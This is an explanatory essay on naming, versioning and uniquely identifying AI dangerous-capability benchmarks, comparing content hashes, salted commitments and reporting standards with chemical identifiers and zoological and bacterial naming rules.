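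The label "MATH" on GPT-5's score of 0.994 gives only the family. The full path adds the composite (Artificial Analysis, a collection of benchmark results), the benchmark (MATH-500), the split ("advanced-math") and the metric (accuracy). For VCT, the family might be SecureBio's capabilities tests, two of which SecureBio modelled on VCT. There would be no composite, the split would be either the full set or the text-only questions, and the metric would be accuracy under SecureBio's marking rule.

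All five levels describe the test, so the path is a good basis for a name. It has no level for a version, so a revised edition has to appear as a separate benchmark, as MATH-500 does. Evaluation Cards handles the run separately, and its check on whether others could repeat a result relies mainly on five settings: temperature and top_p (which control the randomness of the output), the maximum length, the prompt template and the reasoning setting.

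These settings suit a model that answers questions, but an agent's score depends on many other things. For ABC-Bench, SecureBio used the agent harness from Inspect and gave models Python, a command line, a program that searches for similar DNA sequences and a simulator of a laboratory robot. Without the search program, the path through the five levels would stay the same, but evading DNA screening would probably be harder. A full designation for an agentic test should add the harness, the tools, internet access, the limit on time or computation, and the starting state of the simulated environment. The last item would have covered the extra access that models had in Zero Energy. This list is an inference.

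Official guidance does not yet cover agentic evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left them out of its July 2026 best practice, noting that they raise further questions about agent software and the isolated environments where agents work. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agentic capabilities as a priority for the Network's next guidance.

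### What the reporting rules ask for

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM standard in 2025 after consulting 23 experts. It covers most of a full designation for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its checklist includes the number of questions, their type and the scoring method. To describe how the benchmark was run, it also includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

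The checklist has a line for the model's version but none for the test's version. This is surprising, because McCaslin and colleagues complain that some developers significantly alter published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. A developer could complete every line for the shortened Sluice, including "30 tasks", and a reader who had never seen the original would not learn that ten tasks had been removed. Adding a line for the test's version would fix this.

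Developers may want to withhold details of a biological test that could help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer omit sensitive details from the report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Most of a designation can still be published, because a version number or a question count would not help anyone misuse a model.

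NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, AI 800-2, is still provisional. NIST published it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network still cited it as a draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyze and report the results. NIST has since announced a related draft, on measuring how much a model helps its user, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments on that draft are open until 22 February 2027.

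When NIST published AI 800-2, it also asked which terms the field should standardise. Its own draft shows the need, because it uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation". In another response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. If NIST agrees, reports will distinguish more prominently between one success in 16 trials and an average over single attempts.

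The Network's best practice builds on NIST's draft and is more specific about the run. Evaluators should document whether safeguards were on, which company's servers ran the model, how many trials they gave each question and how they combined the results. They should also keep the identifier of the exact code they used. This advice is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, but developers could follow it just as easily. All three documents are voluntary, and for AI evaluations their requirements are published proposals unless an organisation already follows them.

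### Standard conditions or best elicitation

Readers can learn from a complete designation how two runs differed, but not whether they should have. The obvious way to make scores comparable is to give every model the same prompt, tools and number of attempts. If only the model changes, a difference in scores must come from the model or from chance, and a regulator can rank models without judging how skilfully each evaluator worked.

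People who test for dangerous capabilities usually want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, and an attacker has no reason to stick to a standard prompt. A single prompt may also work well for one model and badly for another, so using the same wording for both can make the comparison unfair. OpenAI tries various prompts and supporting software in its capability tests and still describes the results as a lower limit.

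Best elicitation makes the score depend on the evaluator's effort. A developer that works hard at elicitation will report a higher, more worrying score than one that makes little effort, even if their models are equally capable, so developers have an incentive to stop early. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work that found readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation.

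AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records an earlier agreement among the Network's members that evaluators should test either best-case performance or performance in expected use, depending on their objective. The July best practice adds a firmer rule that evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders, though prompts and settings may vary with the purpose. This matches the division between the test, which includes the scoring rule, and the run, which includes the prompting.

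The compromise is sound, but two parts of the Network's own advice make it hard to keep. One part allows evaluators to refine the marking criteria for open-ended questions after seeing some early answers. This may improve the marking, but it also creates a new scoring rule, which needs its own label.

The advice on tuning creates the other difficulty. An evaluator who adjusts prompts on the same questions that produce the final score may end up with prompts that fit only those questions. To prevent this, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. On VCT, that would leave between 64 and 97 of the 322 questions. An evaluator who followed this sound advice but labelled the result only "VCT" would be reporting a score on another unstated subset.

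Much of the dispute goes away if evaluators publish two scores under one name, one from a simple standard run and one from the best elicitation they can manage. Developer B would then publish a score for one attempt without tools alongside its 75%. Readers could compare that score with developer A's 45% and see how much of the 30-point gap came from extra attempts and the added tool. SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex come close to this. Publishing both scores as a general rule for dangerous-capability evaluations is an inference, and outside evaluators may find it difficult to follow because they get little time before a release.

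### When a change needs a new version, and when a new name

In August 2026 OpenAI warned that scores from earlier system cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" to its latest ones, because its policies, graders, datasets and evaluations change over time. The warning concerns tests of whether a model produces forbidden content, but the graders and datasets used in dangerous-capability evaluations change too.

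OpenAI deals with this by printing scores for a few earlier models in the same table as the new ones. Readers can then compare those models, but not one that appears only in an older system card. The scores for earlier models also come from the latest versions of those models, so a score that differs from the one at launch may reflect a change in the test, a change in the model, or both. The name "Production Benchmarks" stays the same throughout, and adding a version number would at least show which cards used the same test.

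The Network recommends version numbers in which the first part is for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. The weakness of this scheme is that it tracks the kind of edit rather than the size of its effect. Correcting the configuration error in Zero Energy would change only the third number, but it may make the test considerably harder.

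A safer rule would go by the effect on scores. Before publishing a revised test, its maker could run a few models on the old and new editions. If any model's score moves by more than it does between repeat runs of one edition, the first number of the version should change. This rule is an inference, and it takes some computing time, but the maker will probably want to run those models anyway. The shortened Sluice would become version 2.0, because dropping ten tasks that every model solves lowers every score except a perfect one. A model that solved 30 of the 40 tasks would fall from 75% to 67% without having changed.

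An evaluation needs a new name when a high score would support a different claim about the model. Sluice 2.0 still measures whether a model can break into a water plant. If the group rewrote the tasks so that the model had to repair the plant's control system, a new version number would not be enough, because readers tend to drop version numbers and would then mistake a defensive skill for an offensive one. The two benchmarks named CVE-Bench could be confused in the same way, since one tests exploiting vulnerabilities and the other tests repairing them.

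OpenAI named its short-answer version of FutureHouse's ProtocolQA test "ProtocolQA Open-Ended". The descriptive term keeps the test's origin visible and avoids a name like "ProtocolQA 2.0", which FutureHouse may want for its own next edition. Whoever maintains the older edition should also state its current status. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, include a field where a benchmark's maker can mark it as maintained, deprecated or superseded.

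### Two designations for one virology test

The table sets out designations for two virology results from 2026. SecureBio published one in April and OpenAI published the other in August.

| | SecureBio, April | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the report | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology |
| Version | Not stated | Not stated |
| Subset | Full set of 322 questions, with images | 350 questions, some with images |
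| Scoring rule | Credit only for selecting all the correct statements | Credit only for selecting all the correct statements and no others |
| Refusals | None occurred | Not stated |
| Model | GPT-5.5, second pre-release checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol, August release |
| Attempts | Mean of at least ten runs | Not stated |
| Reasoning setting | "xhigh" | Maximum |
| Tools | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Content filters off | Not stated |
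| Score | 52.0% | Above the 31% threshold |

The heading alone would not identify the test, but OpenAI credits the questions to SecureBio and quotes the same expert average, 22.1%, that others give for VCT, so it is almost certainly VCT or a close variant. However, OpenAI's set has 350 questions and SecureBio's has 322. If the larger set includes all of the smaller one, a model that scores 52% on the smaller set could score anywhere from 47.8% to 55.8% on the larger. A compiler should keep the results separate until one of the two organisations explains the difference.

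Even two results with identical designations are subject to chance. SecureBio's VCT scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 52.0% and about 54%, the latter without Codex. For a score between them, 53%, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

√(0.53 × 0.47 / 322) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5.5 points, from 47.5% to 58.5%. This is how far the score might plausibly move if SecureBio's virologists had written a different 322 questions of the same kind.

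SecureBio reported its result as 52.0% ± 0.3%. The margin almost certainly describes how much the average varies over SecureBio's ten or more runs, all of which used the same 322 questions. It can't describe variation from the virologists' choice of questions, because a standard error of 0.3 points from that source would require nearly 28,000 questions. Repeating the test averages out randomness in individual answers, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on other questions. If 0.3 is the standard error over ten runs, those runs narrow the interval that accounts for question choice only from about ±5.5 points to ±5.2.

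In AI 800-3, a publication on statistical models for benchmark scores, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions that the set represents. According to Executive Gov, NIST notes that the two may differ and need different calculations. A report that gives a margin of error should therefore state which accuracy the margin applies to.

The narrow margin is the right one for judging whether a software change affected a score on the same questions. Anthropic's new software for VCT lowered Claude Opus 5's score by four points. If that model's answers vary as little between runs as the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's do, the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

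When two models answer the same questions, some of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, so the margin of error for the gap between their scores needs its own calculation. Suppose only one of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 is right on a fifth of the 322 questions. The 95% interval for the gap is then about plus or minus 4.9 points, compared with 7.7 if each had answered a different set. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point lead may well be real on these questions, but it is weak evidence that the model is better at troubleshooting virology in general.

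## Making a unique identifier without asking a registrar

A full designation runs to several lines, which is too long to type into a search box. An identifier can replace the part that describes the test. Software engineers get identifiers for security flaws from offices that assign CVE numbers. AI evaluation has no such office, but a test's maker can create an identifier independently in three ways.

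| Method | Example | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the maker's name in front | university/sluice | Two makers never clash if their prefixes differ | The maker can change the test and keep the identifier |
| Draw a random number | e70acf51-30ef-4c20-b7cc-51704d114d70 | Two people almost never draw the same number | Two people who record the same test get different numbers |
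| Compute it from the content | swh:1:cnt:83baae61… | Identical files give the same string, whoever computes it | The smallest edit gives a new string |

### Prefixes and random numbers

Prefixes would have distinguished the two CVE-Benches, since few readers would confuse zhu/cve-bench with wang/cve-bench. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, names models this way, and *Every Eval Ever* uses the same developer/model form in its records. Extending the form to dangerous-capability tests is a small inference.

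A maker can use its Hugging Face account name as a unique prefix, because Hugging Face doesn't let two users take the same name. This relies on a registry that already exists. Initials aren't guaranteed to be unique. The Canadian AI Safety Institute goes by CAISI, as the US institute did until it became CAISSI, so a test labelled caisi/chem could have come from either country. When a maker's name changes, as the US institute's did, it should keep its old identifiers, because changing the prefix would break every earlier reference, which is worse than an outdated prefix being a little confusing.

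Inconsistent spelling also splits records that belong together. *Every Eval Ever* lists "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 runs) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604 runs) separately among its most frequently tested models. Their combined 1,214 runs would overtake GPT-4's 1,211 for second place. A rule that allows only lower-case letters, digits and hyphens would prevent most of these splits, but the rule wouldn't stop the university group from dropping ten tasks and continuing to use university/sluice.

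A random number avoids arguments about names altogether. The common format is the UUID, or universally unique identifier, whose random version contains 122 random bits. That allows about 5.3 × 10³⁶ values. If people drew a billion of them, the chance that any two would match is roughly

(10⁹)² / (2 × 5.3 × 10³⁶) ≈ 10⁻¹⁹.

A UUID can be relied on to be unique only if software generates it at random. The contributor guide for *Every Eval Ever* gives two sample UUIDs, and the second, a1b2c3d4-5678-90ab-cdef-1234567890ab, is plainly a placeholder that somebody typed. If two contributors pasted it into their files, both files would have the same identifier.

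The larger drawback is that a random number has no connection to the thing it labels. If two databases add Sluice independently, the test will have two identifiers, and readers won't be able to tell from the numbers that both refer to the same test. For both databases to produce the same identifier independently, they would have to derive it from Sluice itself.

### Chemistry's two systems

Chemists have used both identifiers assigned by an office and identifiers produced by computation. The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), part of the American Chemical Society, assigns a registry number to each substance it lists. Water's number is 7732-18-5, and a chemist who doesn't recognise it has to look it up. Depth-First's *Standard InChI* (2021) notes that the intermediaries behind such numbers curate the entries and resolve conflicts, but often charge substantial fees. *InChI, the IUPAC International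 Chemical Identifier* (Heller, McNaught and colleagues, 2015) notes that even the largest registry is incomplete, and that none can list a substance a chemist has only just imagined.

In 2000, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and NIST began work on an identifier that anyone could compute from a molecule's structure. The result was InChI, the International Chemical Identifier. Free software produces it in three steps:

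1. Normalisation converts different drawings of a compound to one form. Chemists may place charges or double bonds differently when they draw the same molecule.
2. Canonicalisation numbers the atoms in a way that doesn't depend on the drawing.
3. Serialisation writes the numbered structure as a line of text.

Heller and colleagues work through the numbering for 2-chlorobutane, a chain of four carbon atoms with a chlorine atom on the second. Leaving hydrogen aside, the software ranks carbon ahead of chlorine and ranks carbons with fewer neighbours first. The two carbons at the ends of the chain tie, because each has one neighbour. The software then compares those neighbours. One end carbon is next to a carbon with two neighbours, and the other is next to the carbon that holds the chlorine, which has three. The first therefore becomes atom 1 and the second atom 2. The inner carbons become 3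 and 4, and the chlorine becomes 5. The finished string is

InChI=1S/C4H9Cl/c1-3-4(2)5/h4H,3H2,1-2H3

where "1S" marks version 1 of the standard form. The formula comes next, followed by the links between the numbered atoms and then the hydrogen on each atom. Two chemists who have never been in contact will get this string even if one draws the chain from left to right and the other from right to left.

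Different people will get the same identifier only if they follow the same recipe. With SMILES, an older notation, several software makers wrote their own methods for choosing one standard string per molecule, and these methods gave different strings for the same molecule. InChI's sponsors therefore allow only one reference program, whose output is correct by definition. A central body still maintains the recipe, but it doesn't have to process every substance.

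That arrangement is vulnerable when few people can maintain the software. InChI's upkeep depended on one expert, Igor Pletnev, who died in 2021, according to the InChI Trust's *IUPAC InChI moves to GitHub to support sustainable chemical standards development*. *Making the InChI FAIR and sustainable while moving to inorganics* (Blanke, Brammer and colleagues, 2024) describes how InChI's developers then moved the code to a public site, documented steps that outsiders had been unable to follow, and fixed more than 3,000 bugs and security issues.

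InChI can also give one substance two identifiers, or two substances the same identifier. Some compounds switch easily between two forms as a hydrogen atom moves, and most chemists regard the forms as one substance. Sayle (2017) gave an example in which the two forms have different InChIs. The cis and trans forms of a platinum compound share a standard InChI, although only the cis form is a cancer drug. The software cuts bonds to metals before it numbers the atoms, which Blanke and colleagues say makes most inorganic InChIs "meaningless at the moment". Ferrocene, an iron atom held between two carbon rings, is therefore represented as three unconnected pieces. CSA Trust's *InChI Update and Request for Interesting Molecules* reports that a version keeping metal bonds was in public testing in the winter of 2025–26. Its output is labelled non-standard to distinguish it from ordinary InChIs.

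Mixtures, polymers and alloys are harder still because they have no single structure to compute an identifier from, though a registrar can assign them a number. AI tests probably divide similarly. A list of questions is easy to turn into a string, but a simulated company network such as Zero Energy is more like an alloy, since two working copies may differ in log files and clock settings that don't affect the test. Its maker could compute an identifier from the files that build the network, but not from the running network.

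### Hashing a question file

A cryptographic hash function can turn a question file, or any other sequence of bytes, into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output. With a good function, it is practically impossible to recover an unknown input from its output or to find two inputs with the same output.

InChI has a hashed form, the InChIKey, because search engines couldn't handle the long strings. Because the key is shorter, different molecules may end up with the same one. The part of the key that represents the molecule's skeleton has 65 bits, and Heller and colleagues estimate a 1.3% chance of any clash in a database of a billion compounds. By 2015, chemists had reported two clashes.

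For source code, the equivalent is the SWHID, or Software Hash Identifier (originally Software Heritage Identifier). The archive Software Heritage developed it and has used it to label more than 50 billion files and other items, according to Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)*. It became an international standard in April 2025. According to the standard's abstract (ISO/IEC, 2025), anyone who has a copy of an item can compute its identifier and check that the copy is intact, without a registry or central authority.

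SWHID's *Core identifiers* gives the method for a single file. The software writes the word "blob", a space, the file's length in bytes and a null byte, and then adds the file's contents. It applies a hash function called SHA-1 to the whole sequence and prints the result as 40 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The sequence doesn't include the file's name, so renaming the file doesn't change the identifier. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, currently uses the same method and can compute the 40 digits with one command.

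The documentation for Git includes an example that can stand in for a very small question file. The file contains one line, "version 1", which is ten bytes long with its line break. Changing the 1 to a 2 gives a second file. Their identifiers are:

```
swh:1:cnt:83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30
swh:1:cnt:1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a
```

Only four of the 40 digits agree, and two unrelated files would agree in two or three by chance. The identifiers prove that the files differ but don't indicate that the difference is a single character.

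Most benchmarks consist of many files, including tasks, reference answers and a scoring script. SWHID gives the whole folder one identifier, which the software computes from the names and identifiers of everything inside. If the university group edits a Sluice task or the scoring script, the folder's identifier changes. One string can therefore identify the test's version, subset and scoring rule, as long as the rule is in the folder.

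SHA-1 has not been fully secure since a 2017 attack made it possible to construct two different files with the same hash. Under SWHID's *Terms and definitions*, the software looks for signs of such a construction and refuses to issue an identifier when it finds them. A maker is very unlikely to produce such a pair by accident.

### When only a typing error has changed

A one-character edit could make a correct concentration in a virology question wrong, but more often it fixes a spelling mistake that would not affect any model's answer. The hash changes completely in either case. If the university group corrects "recieve" in one Sluice task, a database that matches tests by hash alone will start a new series of scores, even though the old and new scores are comparable.

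Part of the remedy is to put the file in a standard form before hashing it, much as InChI normalises a drawing of a molecule. Evaluators could agree on a text encoding, line-break type, file format and question order, so that two laboratories with the same questions in different spreadsheets would get the same identifier. The standard form should preserve spelling and punctuation, because models sometimes respond to small changes in wording. Applying this method to whole tests is an inference.

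Some evaluation projects already hash individual questions. *Every Eval Ever* has a field for a hash of each question's text joined to its reference answer. These hashes proved useful when its developers reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a widely used harness, on three models. For one benchmark, Entity-Matching, the official runs and the reruns used the same recipe but shared no question hashes. The developers found that the data's rows had changed order, causing the software to pick different examples, which could not be detected from the benchmark's name and settings.

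Tidying can't help with a corrected spelling, so the maker also needs a version record, a list that links each identifier to the one before it and gives the reason for the change. For Sluice, with Git's example hashes as stand-ins, it might look like this:

| Version | Content identifier | Change | Comparable with the previous version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 83baae61… | First publication | |
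| 1.0.1 | 1f7a7a47… | Spelling corrected in one task | Yes |
| 2.0.0 | d670460b… | Ten tasks dropped | No |

A compiler who finds scores under the first two identifiers can safely put those scores in one column. The maker chooses the last entry in each row using the rule for new versions, which is based on how a change affects scores.

SWHID already supports records of this kind. Its "revision" identifies a folder at one point in time, along with the author, the date, a message and the identifiers of the preceding revisions. The software computes each revision's identifier partly from those of its predecessors, so changing an early entry changes every later identifier. The record can therefore prove which files came first, but a reader who wants to know whether a correction changed the scores has to trust the maker or ask for test runs.

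A maker can also combine methods. A label such as university/sluice-1.0.1 is easy to read and say aloud, and a content identifier printed beside it lets anyone with the files check what the label refers to. Zacchiroli's *SoftWare Heritage persistent IDentifiers (SWHID)* recommends something similar for shared code, which is to keep the computed identifier and add context, such as the web address where the item came from. Using such a pair for dangerous-capability evaluations is an inference from that advice.

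### Tests that must stay secret

Outsiders can't hash a file they don't have, and many dangerous-capability evaluations are private for good reason. Canada's advice on the matter appears in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in 2026 by the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Evaluators should be as open as possible by default, but they should hold back three kinds of material:

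- question sets with dangerous content, especially on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- findings from adversarial testing that would help someone misuse a model
- test sets that could end up in the training data of later models.

ISED wants evaluators to explain how they built and validated a dangerous question set instead of releasing it, and to supply metadata and perhaps some invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies may see more detail than the public, and a model's developer may need the full findings to fix a weakness.

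The concern about training data applies even to harmless questions, since a model that has seen a test may remember the answers. ISED therefore proposes that evaluators publish only part of a benchmark and use the rest as a control. It doesn't specify the proportion but suggests that only a large hidden share will help much, because developers can generate new training material from whatever questions are public. The hidden and public parts need separate identifiers, or one name will again be attached to scores from two question sets.

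ISED's advice would tell a regulator a good deal about a secret test, but not whether the questions are the same as last year's. A salted hash could settle that. Cryptographers call the technique a commitment, and applying it to dangerous-capability evaluations is an inference. It works as follows:

1. The maker puts the questions, reference answers and scoring rule into one file, and draws a random string of 256 bits, called the salt.
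2. The maker joins the salt to the file, hashes the result with a stronger function, SHA-256, and publishes the hash with the date and the number of questions. The salt and the file stay secret.
3. Later, the maker shows both to an auditor, such as a government institute, which repeats the computation. If the hashes match, the file has not changed since the date of publication.

The public never sees a question, and has to trust only the auditor's report that the hashes matched.

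Without the salt, outsiders could use the published hash to test guesses. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds. Anyone with a leaked copy of a biological weapons test could also confirm that it was genuine. A secret 256-bit salt prevents both, because anyone checking a guess or a leaked copy would also have to guess the salt. The question hashes in *Every Eval Ever* have no salt, so they suit public benchmarks better than secret ones.

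The choice of hash function matters more here than it does for labelling code, because the person who makes the file is the one with a motive to cheat. A maker with two question sets that shared a hash could publish the hash and later produce whichever set was more convenient. SHA-1 is unsuitable for this reason, and a shortened hash would be worse. Heller and colleagues estimated that the skeleton part of the InChIKey, which is a shortened hash, would produce its first accidental clash in a collection of about 6.1 billion molecules. A cheat would need roughly that many attempts to produce a clash on purpose, which an ordinary computer could easily make.

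Even a sound commitment proves only that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed. The developer may have run only half the questions or marked the answers by a different rule, and the auditor would need the logs of the run to find out. The model may have trained on the questions. The questions may also be poor, and the hash would not show whether the file holds a trivial quiz or an expert test.

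Selective disclosure is a subtler problem. A developer could publish hashes for five question sets, run all of them, and later show the auditor only the set that made its model look least dangerous. To rule this out, the developer has to say which hash belongs to which named test before testing, and then account for every hash it has published.

Salts also make it harder to recognise a test that several organisations share. If SecureBio gave the same virology questions to two developers and each chose its own salt, the published hashes would differ even though the files were identical. SecureBio could avoid this by choosing one salt and sending it with the questions. Each developer would then hash the copy it used and print the result in its system card. Matching hashes would show that both used the same set, even if they reported their scores under different headings. A mismatch would reveal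 an honest mix-up, but a dishonest developer could copy SecureBio's hash without computing its own.

Readers would want to know how far SecureBio's 322 virology questions overlap with OpenAI's 350, but a single hash of each set can't show this. SecureBio could instead give each question its own salt and hash, and each organisation could publish the hashes of the questions it used. Anyone could then count the hashes that appear in both lists without reading a question. SecureBio could also retire a question and reveal its text and salt as a sample, while keeping the others hidden.

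### Why a run gets a random number

Content-derived identifiers suit tests because people want to recognise the same test wherever it appears. Two runs of one test, however, are separate events even if every setting is the same, so *Every Eval Ever* gives each run a UUID instead of a fingerprint computed from the model, the benchmark and the settings.

In one of its examples, LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with one harness and 48.8 with another. A fingerprint based only on the model and the benchmark would be identical for both results, and a database that allowed one record per fingerprint would lose one of them. Including the harness would separate these two, but contributors often don't know such details. Averaged over the 31 formats from which the project collects results, only 23% of records state the temperature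 setting and 27% state the platform that ran the model. Two quite different runs with the same gaps in their records would get the same fingerprint.

Random UUIDs don't prevent duplicates. If one contributor copies a score from a paper and another copies it from a leaderboard, the two records will have unrelated UUIDs. The project's checking software warns about a new record that shares its model, benchmark, metric and evaluator with an existing one, but still accepts it. Whoever analyses the data then decides what counts as a duplicate, and the project plans to supply code for the usual criteria. This makes sense because the right criteria depend on the analysis. Someone studying random variation needs every repeat, while someone ranking models wants one score for each. Analysts can also merge records later, but they can't recover one that the database discarded. However, a user who averages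 the scores without checking for duplicates may count some of them twice.

The project's proposed rules treat corrections like version records, so nobody edits an accepted record. To fix a typo in an identifier, a contributor adds a new record, and the old and new records point to each other through the "superseded_by" and "preceded_by" fields. A record based on faulty data stays in place with a retraction notice so people can still reproduce earlier analyses that relied on it.

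*Every Eval Ever* uses all three methods: a prefix for the model, a random number for the run and a hash for each question. The benchmark still goes by whatever name the source gave it. The project's list of its most common benchmarks has separate lines for "MMLU-PRO", with 4,574 runs, and "MMLU-Pro leaderboard", with 2,220.

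## Deciding which name stands: priority, conflicts and renaming

An identifier can distinguish the two CVE-Benches, but people will go on using the name and need to know which test it belongs to. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) publishes detailed rules for such disputes over animal names in the International Code of Zoological Nomenclature. According to ICZN's *Preamble*, the Code exists to keep animal names stable and universal and to make each one unique. It settles what to call a species after zoologists have decided where that species ends and the next begins, and doesn't restrict what they may decide.

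### How zoologists choose between names

A name is eligible for priority only if its author has published it properly. Under ICZN's *Article 8. What constitutes published work*, the work must provide a public and permanent scientific record, and readers must be able to obtain it, free or for money, when it first appears. An electronic work also needs fixed content and layout, a publication date and an entry in ICZN's online register. A name doesn't count if its author disclaims it in the work itself, but a retraction after publication does not remove it.

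Early online access doesn't give a name an earlier date. The ICZN's *Post-print publication amendments to the International Code of Zoological Nomenclature* (2020) treats preliminary online versions, meeting abstracts and posters for attendees as unpublished. A printed preprint with its own date can still count as published.

The author must also describe how the animal differs from others. ICZN's *Article 13. Names published after 1930* illustrates this with two imaginary species. One author prints a 1,021-letter gene sequence that supposedly sets the species apart, and the name qualifies. The other reports only that the gene differs by 3.57% from that of a related species, and the name doesn't qualify because the percentage doesn't identify any feature of the animal.

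The oldest qualifying name normally stands. ICZN's *Article 23. Principle of Priority* gives the example of a zoologist who merges three groups, named Aus in 1850, Cus in 1870 and Bus in 1800. The merged genus takes the name Bus. Aus and Cus become junior synonyms, but a zoologist who considers the merger a mistake may use them again.

Two animals can't share a scientific name either. Under ICZN's *Article 52. Principle of Homonymy*, only the older of two homonyms may remain in use. Under ICZN's *Article 60. Replacement of junior homonyms*, the other animal takes its next-oldest name or, if it has none, a new one. The spiny anteater, which English speakers still call the echidna, lost a scientific name this way. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, Forster had named a genus of moray eels Echidna in 1777, so Cuvier's later use of the name was invalid, and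 Illiger replaced it with Tachyglossus in 1811.

Anyone who discovers such a conflict should tell the author of the later name, if still alive, and give them at least a year to replace it. This guidance comes from ICZN's *Appendix A Code of Ethics*, which leaves compliance to each zoologist's conscience.

Zoologists establish which animal a name refers to by tying it to a name-bearing type, which for a species is usually one preserved specimen. ICZN's *Article 61. Principle of Typification* calls the type "the objective standard of reference". If a zoologist decides that one species of beetle is really two, the old name stays with the species that includes the type specimen, and the other needs a different name. Under ICZN's *Article 72. General provisions*, anyone naming a new species since 2000 has had to designate a type at the same time. Museums hold types in trust for science, and they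 should label them clearly, let researchers study them and publish lists of what they hold.

Types also show whether zoologists can dispute that two names are synonyms. Names with the same type are objective synonyms, and nobody can separate them. Names with different types are subjective synonyms if a zoologist assigns both types to one species, and another zoologist may disagree. For example, two names for Australian rosella parrots, elegans (1788) and flaveolus (1837), have different types. Zoologists who put both birds in one species call it elegans and keep flaveolus for a subspecies.

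Publication dates don't establish priority between names published at the same time. In 1758 Linnaeus published two names, Strix scandiaca and Strix nyctea, in the same book for what zoologists now regard as one bird, the snowy owl. ICZN's *Article 24. Precedence between simultaneously published names, spellings or acts* leaves the choice to the "First Reviser", the first author to cite both names in a published work and select one. As First Reviser, Lönnberg chose scandiaca in 1931. The same procedure applies when an author spells a new name in two ways, but that author can also settle the matter by using one of the spellings in a later work.

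Strict priority would cause trouble whenever somebody found a forgotten name in an old book. Article 23.9 therefore requires zoologists to keep the later name if two conditions are both met:

- nobody has used the older name as valid since 1899
- at least 10 authors have used the later name in at least 25 works, all within the past 50 years and spanning at least 10 years.

Anyone who invokes the exception must cite both names and give evidence of use. A mere entry in an index or list doesn't count as use. If a case doesn't meet these conditions but using the older name would still cause confusion, a zoologist can ask the Commission for a ruling. Others should keep using the later name until it rules.

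### The bacteriologists' fresh start

Bacteriologists also followed priority, counting from 1 May 1753, and it left them with many names they couldn't interpret. *Approved Lists of Bacterial Names*, a page on LPSN, the main database of bacterial names, quotes the bacteriologists Sneath and Brenner on the problem. There were tens of thousands of old names, and bacteriologists could tell exactly which bacteria were meant for only about 2,500 of them.

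In 1973 an international committee set out to keep only bacterial names with an adequate description and, if the organism could grow in a laboratory, a living reference culture. Its Approved Lists came out on 1 January 1980. Every earlier name not on them lost its standing, and priority started again from that date.

In *The status Candidatus for uncultured taxa of Bacteria and Archaea*, Pallen (2021) estimates that the reset removed over 20,000 names and kept around 2,300, roughly one in ten. LPSN's *Number of published names* (2017) counts 2,335 names on the lists, including 1,792 species and 290 genera.

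The work took nearly seven years. Skerman, McGowan and Sneath (1989) thank more than 120 specialists in their introduction to *Approved Lists of Bacterial Names (Amended)*. The committee deleted many names because it could not locate a culture, and kept or deleted others depending on whether it could get the necessary information. Some names therefore disappeared because records were missing, whether or not the organism was distinct.

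The committee also had to make exceptions to its own standard. Pallen lists more than 50 species whose names the committee kept without a culture, including the bacteria that cause syphilis and leprosy. Those names would not qualify under today's rules.

The lists also contained mistakes. According to LPSN, they mentioned Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, only in a footnote, and a judicial commission later had to confirm that the name was valid. Tsukamura had named *Rhodococcus sputi* in 1978, but the committee left it off the lists, so Tsukamura and Yano revived the name in 1985. In 2001, taxonomists pointed out that the 1978 name had been valid under the rules all along.

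A less obvious problem is that a deleted name becomes available for another organism. Skerman and colleagues could only urge bacteriologists not to reuse names in confusing ways. "Klebsiella aerogenes" was one of the names that lost standing in 1980, and according to The Microbiologist, strains with that name should now be called *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. In 2017 bacteriologists gave the name to a different species, previously *Enterobacter aerogenes*, so it refers to different bacteria in a paper from the 1970s and one from 2020.

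Names kept changing after the reset because bacteriologists continued to reclassify organisms. Minutes of the *International Committee on Systematics of Prokaryotes* (2026) record complaints from medical and veterinary practitioners about frequent changes. The committee responded by publishing a *List of Recommended Names for bacteria of medical importance* in 2025. The list comes with a reminder that most name changes are not mandatory, so hospitals need not adopt the newest name automatically.

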